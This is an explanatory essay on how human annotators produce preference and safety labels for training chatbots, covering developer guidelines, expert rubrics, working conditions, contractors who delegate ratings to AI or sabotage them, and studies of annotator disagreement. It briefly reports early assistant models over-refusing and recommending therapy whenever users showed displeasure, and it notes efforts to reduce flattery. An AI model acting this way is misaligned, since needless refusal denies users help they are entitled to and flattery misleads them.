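By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were both training general-purpose assistants, but they handled annotators very differently. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gave candidate annotators a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI used flexible cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

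Half of this test selected people who already judged as the researchers did, while the question about cultural groups was meant to bring in people with a wider range of knowledge. These aims can conflict, since someone who knows that a phrase is an insult in her community may fail the test if the researchers don't know this. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, describes screening annotators for agreement with each other and with experts as typical.

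Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions as they learned what they wanted to measure. For the final evaluations, they had annotators put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, unless a response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about something high-stakes such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, they relied on annotators' own preferences, asking them which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

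Anthropic left the standard much more open. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that annotators mostly used their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic selected annotators by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring agreement, because it expected that people who held interesting conversations would also judge responses well. The researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as worthwhile as a smaller one with careful checks.

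An open definition doesn't guarantee a wide range of views. Early in the project, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and Anthropic chose its regular annotators from this group. It also discarded every comparison in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference, so the dataset contained few cases that people found hard to decide. Workers on Mechanical Turk, most of them presumably paid per task, labelled much faster than those on the freelancing site Upwork. On Upwork, Anthropic found it easier to pay by the hour and to get very high-quality conversations.

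Anthropic told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to check facts. Annotators often preferred responses containing broken web links, although they could easily have checked the links by clicking on them.

The task format also had an unplanned effect. When annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful response and continued the conversation from it. The data therefore showed what the model should avoid, but contained few good examples of how to handle a harmful request. Early models learned to refuse or to recommend therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's researchers had wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and trying to talk the user out of it. They partly fixed this by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and planned to have annotators choose the best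 response in future.

Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed on about 63% of labels, a rate the researchers called poor. This figure and InstructGPT's 72.6% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that screening works.

| Project | Task | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2019 (Reddit) | Best of four | Researcher and annotator | 38% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2019 (Reddit) | Best of four | Two annotators | 46% |
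| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Better of two | Researcher and annotator | 77% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Better of two | Two annotators | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine | Two screened annotators | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ranking of four to nine | Two unscreened annotators | 77.3% |
| Anthropic assistant, 2022 | Better of two | Researcher and annotator | about 63% |

InstructGPT's figure compares annotators with each other, while Anthropic's compares them with researchers. OpenAI's annotators judged responses to prompts from strangers, so they all had to guess what the user wanted. Anthropic's annotators judged responses to their own questions and knew what they wanted, but the researchers who later labelled the same conversations had to guess. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference in knowledge rather than from poor judgment. Anthropic's figure also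 rests on only about 320 comparisons, which its researchers suspected were unusually hard.

The similarity of the two responses can affect agreement more than any of this. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest. That 15-point range, among the same kind of people doing the same task, is wider than the gap between the agreement rates for InstructGPT and Anthropic.

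Comparing the projects cannot show which practice affected agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic differed in how they selected, trained and paid annotators and in how they worded the question, and all four practices also changed between OpenAI's summarisation projects. No project varied one of them while keeping the others fixed. The closest comparison within a project comes from InstructGPT, where unscreened annotators agreed with each other slightly more than screened ones did.

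### One rule at a time

Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their screened annotators whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected group or contained violent content.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 short rules for training Sparrow, a chatbot that looked up evidence for its answers. The rules, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), include "Do not make statements which are threatening" and one against giving financial advice. The researchers drew on published research about harmful language and consulted an in-house lawyer on the rules about legal, medical and financial advice. In one task, an annotator saw a single rule,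 tried to make the chatbot break it, and then said whether the chatbot had broken it.

Glaese and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on whether a chatbot had broken any specific harm rule than on whether it had broken a general rule against harm. They collected 1,078 conversations. In about half, annotators tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In the rest, they tried to make it say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed in the instructions as examples. Other annotators then judged every conversation against all the rules. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for the specific harm rules and 0.37 for the general rule.

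This is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies, because the conversations were the same. Its weakness is that each person judged at most five rules per conversation, so the combined verdict on the specific rules may pool several people's answers, while the general verdict was one person's answer.

Specific rules also made annotators look for problems they would otherwise have overlooked. People with the general instruction rarely tried to get financial advice out of the chatbot, although it was on their list. But at least 19 of their 566 conversations, about 3%, contained a kind of harm that the specific rules missed, mostly misinformation or dangerous information. Annotators who only answer questions about a fixed list of rules can't report a harm that the list doesn't cover.

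DeepMind had other annotators choose the better response without reference to the rules. Many had never seen the rules and may have unknowingly preferred responses that broke them, so the same model was trained on judgments made under two different standards.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that annotators who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, while those who gave one overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. To give an overall preference, annotators must decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and they may differ on this even if they agree on which response is safer. Separate questions leave that disagreement unresolved. In this project, the developers made the tradeoff themselves during training instead of leaving it to each annotator.

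### Annotators who filled gaps in safety instructions

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI report that when their safety instructions were too vague, annotators had to rely on their own assumptions, which could make the model too cautious or judgmental. For example, some annotators ranking responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

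An annotator who pictured an American user would have been right to prefer the hotline number. If most of her colleagues pictured the same user, agreement would have been high, so checking it would not have revealed the problem. A researcher had to notice that the shared assumption was wrong for many users. Fixing the data would then normally mean paying people to relabel it.

Mu and colleagues moved most of the judging to a language model. They wrote simple statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. They also specified which kinds of request the chatbot should answer or refuse, and in what style. A grader model estimated whether each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. If the policy changed, they could edit the statements instead of collecting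 new labels.

The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. Part of this advantage is built in, because the researchers' policy defined the correct answers and the rules encoded the same policy, whereas annotators had applied it through instructions that left gaps. The result shows that a grader can follow a policy closely, but it doesn't test whether users would prefer that policy to the annotators' judgment.

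### Experts write the rubric and a model applies it

In 2025 and 2026, developers extended this approach well beyond safety, with experts writing the rubrics and grader models applying them. This suits difficult questions, where few people can judge the answers and an expert's time is expensive. Grader models can also use the same rubric to score responses from future models.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025 (Arora et al.), tests how well chatbots handle 5,000 conversations about health. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, to write 48,562 distinct criteria for grading the responses. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A grader model decides which criteria a response meets, and the score is the response's total points divided by the maximum it could have earned. Developers can also use this kind of score as a reward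 in training.

Arora and colleagues checked the grader on 34 criteria validated by physician consensus. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. The check tested whether a response meets an existing criterion. Physicians can agree on that while disagreeing about whether the criterion belongs in the rubric or how many points it deserves. The 34 criteria recur in many conversations, but they are a tiny fraction of the total, and most of the others are specific to a single conversation.

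Suppose a user writes that she has had a headache for two days. Response A lists the warning signs that need urgent care, and response B asks about her symptoms before giving advice. One physician's rubric gives eight points for listing warning signs and four for asking questions, while a second physician's gives four for warning signs and eight for questions. Under the first rubric, A scores 8 out of 12, or 67%, and B scores 33%. Under the second, the scores are reversed. Both physicians and the grader would agree on what each response contains. If the developer asked both physicians to compare the responses directly, it would record one vote for each, but if it asked only one of them to write the rubric, it would record a clear win for one response and no disagreement.

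Disagreement therefore moves from labelling to rubric writing, where it is harder to measure. Developers routinely measure agreement on labels because several people can label the same pair. To measure agreement on rubrics, a developer would have to pay several experts to write rubrics independently for the same prompt, then compare criteria that may express the same idea in different words. It would be simpler to score the same responses with each expert's rubric and count how often the highest-scoring response changes.

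An expert's unusual criterion also has more influence than an annotator's unusual label, because it affects every response the grader scores for that prompt rather than a single comparison. Omissions can also shape what a model learns. OpenAI's 2019 instructions didn't mention copying, and the model learned to copy. Similarly, a rubric that rewards five medical facts but has no criterion for length could teach a model to write a very long answer containing all five. Negative criteria can guard against this, but only if the writer foresees the problem.

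Independent experts don't always write the criteria. In the work on rule-based rewards, OpenAI's own researchers wrote them. For PaperBench (2025), a test of whether AI agents can replicate research papers, OpenAI developed the rubrics with the papers' authors, who know the work best but may favor their own methods. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI had language models write criteria, guided by reference answers, and trained other models on the resulting scores. If no person reviews the criteria, human judgment enters only through the reference answers and the prompt for the model that writes the rubric.

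A rubric can also preserve disagreement. Two physicians who rank the headache responses differently may both accept a criterion that the response should mention urgent warning signs. A developer could keep the shared criteria, store each physician's weights separately, and report a range of scores instead of a single one. This would record why the physicians disagreed, which a pair of opposite votes doesn't.

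### How much goes unpublished

OpenAI published long extracts from its annotation guidelines in its early papers, but in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 it declined to give any details of how it had built its datasets, citing competition and safety. Much of what outsiders know about more recent guidelines comes from leaks and from annotators.

Academic researchers, who have less to lose by publishing, also leave out a great deal. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. Papers described annotator recruitment for 90.4% of tasks and gave the number of items for 86.0%, but researchers released the guidelines for only 34.1% and described annotator training for 18.7%. Papers also often left out pay, agreement figures and how the researchers resolved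 disagreements.

Studies in which people evaluated a model's output disclosed less than studies that built a dataset. This is worrying for preference data because a claim that people prefer one chatbot to another depends on what the evaluators were told to look for. In 2022, the main conferences introduced a checklist for authors that covers annotation. It had no clear effect, since reporting was already improving before 2022 and improved more slowly afterwards.

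These percentages are approximate. A language model extracted the information from the papers, and its results matched a human-checked standard about as well as people matched each other, but people often disagreed about whether guidelines were available. The sample also favoured papers that mention annotation in their title or abstract, so reporting in other papers may be worse. Researchers who didn't describe training or pay may still have trained their annotators and paid them well. The survey covers academic papers, so it doesn't measure how much commercial developers withhold.

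In their papers, developers also report little about what annotators thought of the rules. Ouyang and colleagues did run a voluntary, anonymous survey, which 19 of their roughly 40 contractors answered. All 19 agreed that the instructions made the task clear, and 17 thought the pay was fair. Contractors who disliked the work may have been less likely to answer, and OpenAI had worked closely with this team through a shared chat room, which would be hard to keep up with thousands of people.

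## What annotators and field researchers report about the work

Much of what developers leave out comes from researchers who spent weeks in annotation offices, a union that surveyed the industry, and annotators who talked to reporters or leaked their instructions. These accounts describe what annotators did when they had to apply a rule to a confusing item or under a short deadline, which developers' papers hardly mention. But outsiders rarely see the labels, so the accounts can't measure how much a rule changed the data.

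### Guessing what the client wants

The closest observation of annotators at work predates ChatGPT and concerns image labelling. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two companies that label data for clients. One, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, at $1.70 an hour. The other, in Sofia, used about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture. The researchers also drew on 24 interviews with annotators and managers at these companies, managers at three larger ones, and staff at a computer vision firm in Berlin.

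A prospective client asked an annotation team in Buenos Aires to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station on video, but gave almost no instructions and let the team choose the categories. The annotators started counting, lost track, and settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then they had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. The client had given the same job to rival companies and planned to hire whichever company did best. The team's quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

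Without guidelines, this team relied on what it thought the client's views were rather than on its own, because the client would decide who got the contract. When Miceli and colleagues asked what quality meant, people at the annotation companies said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

On ordinary projects, annotators took their doubts to their superiors. In Buenos Aires, questions went from annotator to reviewer, then to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. Miceli and colleagues saw this far more often than discussion among annotators. Referring questions upward removes disagreement before anyone can measure it. If the client rules that SUVs are cars, everyone labels them as cars, and the agreement score doesn't show that anyone was unsure. One reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client rejected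 the work and she concluded that she had "been wrong all along".

A project in Sofia asked annotators to label people in phone photographs by sex, age group and ethnicity. The client's email listed seven ethnic labels, including Caucasian, Korean and "Afroamerican", but none specifically for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. A visiting researcher thought the labels were far from obvious. Nobody on the team had asked Ali, the annotator who managed the project, about them, and her questions surprised him. "Everything is clear!" he said, zooming in on a face and pointing to the skin around the eyes.

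Annotators at both companies often called the labels self-evident. Miceli and colleagues take this as a sign of the client's power, arguing that people accept the categories so completely that they stop noticing somebody chose them. That may be right about ethnicity, but some labels, such as "motorcycle", are obvious, and annotators may have called many labels self-evident because they were. The theory is also hard to test because it can explain the result whether or not annotators object. The interviews in Sofia don't help much, because the company proposed the interviewees and most of them spoke too little English to explain their thinking in depth.

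Annotators also had practical reasons to like firm rules. Several said that clear instructions and fewer categories made the work easier, and that deadlines were often too short. The freelancers in Sofia earned nothing for the time they spent puzzling over a category.

### Rising targets and rejected work

Salaried annotators don't lose money by stopping to think, but they may still lack the time. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India by video between December 2020 and July 2021. They also interviewed ten people who managed annotation work and twelve practitioners, mostly engineers, who used the labels. All three researchers worked at Google, and recruitment agencies found the participants. Most of the annotators labelled images for self-driving cars, usually as full-time employees of annotation companies.

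These companies set a daily target, often by averaging the output of a trial group, so some people were bound to struggle. Once most annotators could meet the target, the company raised it. One woman's target rose from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65 over a few weeks. Images that a reviewer sent back didn't count towards the day's total, and annotators received no bonus for meeting the target or pay for the extra hours. Some targets also didn't depend on the type of work, so marking every pixel of a street scene counted the same as drawing boxes around objects, and annotators came to think of quick tasks as the good ones.

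Reviewers then checked every annotation. Each company had about one reviewer for every four or five annotators. A senior reviewer rechecked a sample, and a project manager checked again before delivery. By then, accuracy was usually around 98%, though some companies demanded zero errors. Because the client defined what counted as an error, 98% accuracy means the corrected labels nearly always matched what the client wanted.

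One client rejected a set of road images because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, although the guidelines hadn't asked for this. One annotator pointed out that the two were hard to tell apart in some images, and that the distinction was useless beyond a fence, where no car would drive. His superiors treated this as an excuse for laziness. Another annotator, explaining when to label an object "no class", said the label wasn't necessarily right but reflected "the criteria from the client up to their liking".

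The annotators in Sofia found their labels obvious and at least one in India thought his were pointless, but they all supplied what the client asked for. What annotators think of the labels hardly matters to a car company, which is entitled to decide whether grass should be labeled as gravel, but it would matter to a chatbot developer who collected labels this way and then described them as human preferences.

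Many of the Indian annotators took pride in supplying data that AI systems needed, and one saw a client adopt his suggestion about a magnifying-glass button in the labelling software. But Wang and colleagues found that annotators' comments on the labels themselves rarely had any effect.

### Scoring ChatGPT's answers

Recent chatbot work also combines written rules with guesses about what users want. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. Under one leaked guide, responses should be accurate and fit the user's intent, in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and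 to avoid presenting itself as a person.

Reasonable people disagree about how much warmth is appropriate. Suppose a user writes that he has failed an exam. One response opens with two sentences of sympathy, and the other goes straight to the rules for retaking it. A contractor might prefer the first response but choose the second because a reviewer recently marked her down for rewarding flattery.

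The written summaries are useful when two contractors disagree. For the exam responses, they may show that one contractor thought the user wanted comfort and the other thought he wanted a date. OpenAI could then treat the item as ambiguous instead of attributing the different labels to taste. Some prompts also come with notes on the user's earlier conversations, so contractors have to guess less about what the user wants.

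### Five minutes for a three-hour video

In September 2025 the Guardian reported that people who rated Google's AI through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, had 15 minutes for a task, down from 30. Raters had also complained about time limits in a 2023 Bloomberg report, excerpted by OSNews, which drew on accounts from six Google contract workers and on documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes.

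In 2023, Google told raters in some cases to grade answers from Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, "based on your current knowledge or quick web search", and said they didn't need to do a rigorous fact check, according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. One training example concerned Bard's recommended doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater who approved a plausible but wrong dose after a quick search would have followed the instructions.

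For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and earned a median of $15 an hour. About 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short for accurate work.

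More than 60% of annotators skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of short time limits, and 33% did so every week. This may protect the quality of an individual's work, but if careful annotators skip the long and difficult items, the labels for those items will come disproportionately from people who are willing to hurry.

The way workers are paid makes them more likely to hurry. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. As this worker understood the system, someone who took ten minutes was paid for five. Another Telus worker in the survey earned $14 an hour, and at that rate, being paid for five minutes of a ten-minute task works out to $7 an hour. The fastest response is to watch parts of the video and report no violations, so rule-breaking late in a long video would be the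 most likely to be missed.

A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform, described a harsher rule on some projects, where a task expired after an hour and anyone who hadn't submitted it by then earned nothing for that hour. The worker also described two-hour tasks that involved provoking a model into misbehaving, which paid nothing if the model hadn't misbehaved by the end.

Under that rule, annotators have good reason to try attacks they already know will work, and to report a borderline response as a model failure when time is nearly up. The developer would collect many examples of familiar weaknesses but learn less about unusual ones that take three hours to find. An annotator who tried hard and failed would also leave no evidence that the model had resisted.

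Vendors pass on pressure from their own clients. A contractor on Google projects recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating said workers would lose their jobs unless they got their times down, because the company hadn't secured the project yet. The petrol station team in Buenos Aires was in a similar position, working on a trial for a client who was comparing several bidders.

### Rating what you don't understand

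Skipping also lets annotators avoid tasks they lack the knowledge to judge. In December 2024 Google largely removed this option for people rating Gemini through GlobalLogic, according to internal guidance that TechCrunch saw and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises. Under the old guidelines, raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or maths. Under the new ones, they were not to skip specialist prompts but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. Raters could still skip tasks that were missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

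One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also judge style, format and other features, and that individual ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but together help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were only scoring what they understood.

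The reply is partly convincing. Someone who can't follow a proof can still see that its layout is messy. The old rule also relied on raters to recognise what they didn't know, so it would have screened out modest people more reliably than overconfident ones. Whether the new rule did harm depends on what happened to the notes. A novice's rating was useful if Google scored layout separately from correctness. If it combined everything into one score, a neat but wrong proof could score higher than a messy correct one.

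Google uses the ratings only for measurement, but inflated scores can still affect how a model is developed. If they lead a developer to believe that a model is good at medicine, the developer may release it sooner or spend the next month improving something else.

In the union survey, 20% of respondents said that several times a day they were assigned tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and another 26% said this happened several times a week. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas reported almost no training, an accuracy target of 97%, and instructions that didn't cover many of the responses that came up. A worker who can't skip a task, doesn't know the answer and has to be right 97% of the time will probably look for the answer a reviewer is likely to accept.

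### Rejection without reasons

Annotators need feedback to guess what a reviewer wants, and many get very little. Only 14% of the people in the union survey said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker with experience on several platforms said that rejections often came without a reason and that this made it impossible to improve.

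The former Outlier worker said the projects were "subjective but they like to say it is objective". The worker had expertise in business, and a reviewer without it had marked down one of their answers. The worker could appeal, but managers often advised people to raise their average by submitting more good work instead. That was probably sensible advice for someone who wanted to keep working, but it means the reviewer's verdict stands in the dataset, right or wrong, and the next annotator with the same opinion has less reason to express it.

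Instructions could also change during the work. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that bad instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. When instructions change this often, two annotators who label similar items a week apart may disagree because they are following different versions. Anyone who later analyses the labels without the dates and versions will mistake this for a difference of opinion.

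The Guardian describes a more direct way of removing disagreement among Google's raters. When two of them scored the same item differently, they met to reach a consensus, and one rater said that in practice the more forceful of the two got the other to change the score. As with the researchers' discussions at OpenAI, the matching scores don't show whether one person spotted an error or gave in. Storing the scores from before the meeting as well would take almost no extra effort.

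Losing an argument with a reviewer is worse if it can end the job. In the union survey, 31% of respondents (about 50 people) had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. The former Outlier worker was locked out for three months for breaking unspecified community guidelines. Support sent what looked like a template email, and the account was restored only after a manager who knew the worker stepped in. The worker suspected that software had flagged the account by mistake. People who don't know what triggered a suspension may avoid doing anything unusual.

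Work also ends for reasons unrelated to the annotator. In an account featured by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. The data vendor Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". If Fowler's projects ran one after another, they lasted about two weeks each. The annotators on OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project had training, office hours and repeated feedback to help them learn the researchers' standard. Someone who changes projects every two weeks has to rely on the written guidelines and habits from the last job.

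### Handing the work to a chatbot

Annotators who lack time or interest can have an AI model judge for them. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. According to one document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the job.

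Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that it hires people for their expertise and judgment, that its contracts prohibit using language models on projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software and has caught some of them using AI to rate AI outputs.

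Annotators who delegate their judgments to a chatbot would distort preference data while raising agreement, a standard measure of data quality. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B, and a popular chatbot always picks A. If everyone judges honestly, two randomly chosen annotators agree 58% of the time. If one annotator in five asks the chatbot instead, agreement rises to about 64%, which would look like an improvement to the project manager, but B's share of the labels falls from 30% to 24%.

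The leaked instructions tell reviewers to watch for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work, and to judge the overall pattern. Reviewers must not run AI detection software, which the document calls unreliable, or use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also must not tell annotators what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

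Secrecy makes sense as a guard against cheating, but it leaves an honest annotator who writes tidy prose and likes dashes unable to defend herself. One contractor said that people often post examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI, and that the answer is usually yes. Perhaps AI use is that common, or perhaps people who expect to find it see it everywhere and nobody in the channel knows the true answer.

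Most of these signs appear only in writing. A contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better and then clicks on it leaves no prose to inspect. Checking for these signs therefore protects written critiques better than ratings. It may also teach contractors to write their own explanations but let a chatbot choose the ratings.

### Choosing the worst answer on purpose

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they had felt guilty about the work at first, and now either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst output. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

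That is probably right about one person on a large project, but the two habits would do different amounts of damage if they spread. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer the better response in a pair. If a tenth of all annotators started choosing at random, the better response's share of the labels would fall to 86%. If the same tenth always chose the response they thought most people would reject, that share would fall to about 81%. Many projects also collect only one label per pair, so no other annotator can outvote a saboteur on the pairs he judges.

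Saboteurs are also harder to catch than people who choose at random. Repeated items expose random answers, but someone who reliably picks the worst response will give the same answer each time. Gold questions would expose both, unless the saboteur recognises them and answers correctly. A larger bonus might not help, because this contractor said they objected to the work, not the pay.

In economic models of careless annotators, people guess to save effort. These models leave out annotators like this contractor, who anonymously admitted to sometimes making an effort to get the answer wrong. One admission doesn't show that such sabotage is common.

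### Who talks, and what outsiders can check

People with grievances have more reason to answer a union's survey or contact a reporter than people who are content. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their survey on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. A random sample of 160 would give percentages accurate to within about eight points, regardless of how many annotators there are. The error in a sample of volunteers could be much larger, and nobody can calculate it.

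Research in Europe suggests that such samples may overrepresent people who badly need the income. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a study by Claartje ter Hoeven's team in which only about 8% of data workers depended completely on the work as their main source of income. In the American survey, 45% had no other job. The questions and labour markets differ, but workers who can easily leave a project are probably less afraid of a reviewer. Despite their complaints, the union's respondents valued flexible hours and working from home, and many wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved.

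Companies often don't respond to reports about the work or disclose basic facts about it. GlobalLogic declined to comment when The Nation (2025) reported on its raters' demands for better pay and job security. The size of Google's rating workforce isn't public, but someone who had worked with the raters gave The Nation an estimate of up to 12,000 people across seven to ten contractors.

Confidentiality agreements also limit what annotators and researchers can report. Cox's sources spoke anonymously because their employers hadn't permitted them to talk to the press, and one contractor in the union survey couldn't describe her work in detail even on her CV. Miceli and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements before entering either company, and the client for a project on damaged cars asked them not to publish its labels.

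The evidence for some of these findings is stronger than for others. Leaked documents are good evidence that a rule existed, but not that anyone followed it. Complaints about short deadlines come from Sofia in 2019, India in 2021 and the United States in 2025, from salaried staff and freelancers, and from academics as well as a union, so they are unlikely to reflect only a few bitter people. The evidence of AI use comes from several contractors, Mercor's own statements and a document about catching it, while the claim of deliberate sabotage comes from one person.

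Developers could check much of this with data they already hold. Google knows when it changed the skipping rule, which prompts needed specialist knowledge, and which raters added a note saying they lacked it. It could ask experts to rate a sample of those prompts from before and after December 2024 and count how often the original raters agreed with the experts.

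## What disagreement in existing feedback datasets consists of

Researchers outside the companies mostly work from labels someone else collected. They can't rerun a project under different rules, so they look for patterns that carelessness wouldn't produce. One is self-consistency, because an annotator who clicks at random will often answer differently when shown the same item again.

Few datasets contain repeated items, so analysts also use other methods. When several annotators label each item, analysts can find the items people disagree on. Written reasons may show that two people read a prompt differently, although people can also make up a reason for a careless choice. Comparing groups of annotators can reveal differences that random clicking wouldn't produce, if the groups worked under the same rules.

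### Length, taste and unclear prompts

Zhang and colleagues had several annotators' labels for every pair of responses in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They selected the pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 of these pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then coded 50 more from each.

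| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Factual errors and broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

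The columns add up to more than 160% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste explains most disagreement, and that style or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of it. One user, for example, asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses were passable nonsense verse, so neither choice seems like a mistake.

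However, the coders inferred these causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so the coders could have attributed a disagreement to length even if one annotator had clicked at random. The 75% figure shows that most contested pairs gave people something reasonable to disagree about, but not that they disagreed for that reason. The coders agreed moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. With only 50 pairs per dataset, the 38% for length could be anywhere from about 25% to 52%.

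### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether each label reflects an opinion, and they place annotators' answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers. People form constructed preferences, which are in the middle of the spectrum, on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. These preferences carry some information but can change with the wording. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and across wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues add a separate category, measurement artifacts, for answers that come from misreading or a confusing task.

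They propose checking whether an annotator gives the same answer at different times, when the request is reworded, when the order of the two responses is reversed, and on different items that involve the same value. None of these four checks would catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "comforting", because her answers would be consistent.

To check consistency over time, they used PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, and in 136 of these (20%) the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In about half of the 136, the two responses differed slightly, so some of the difference in scores may have been justified. In 44 pairs, the prompt, response and model were all identical. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How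 can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the 14 was a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54. She may have seen it as balanced once and evasive the other time. But the classification depends heavily on the topic. The researchers reasoned that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 pairs with generic content as non-attitudes. An annotator who wasn't paying attention would have produced the same scores.

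They also report that the typical PRISM annotator contradicted herself on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The paper's appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. That larger set probably includes similar prompts with quite different responses, which annotators should score differently.

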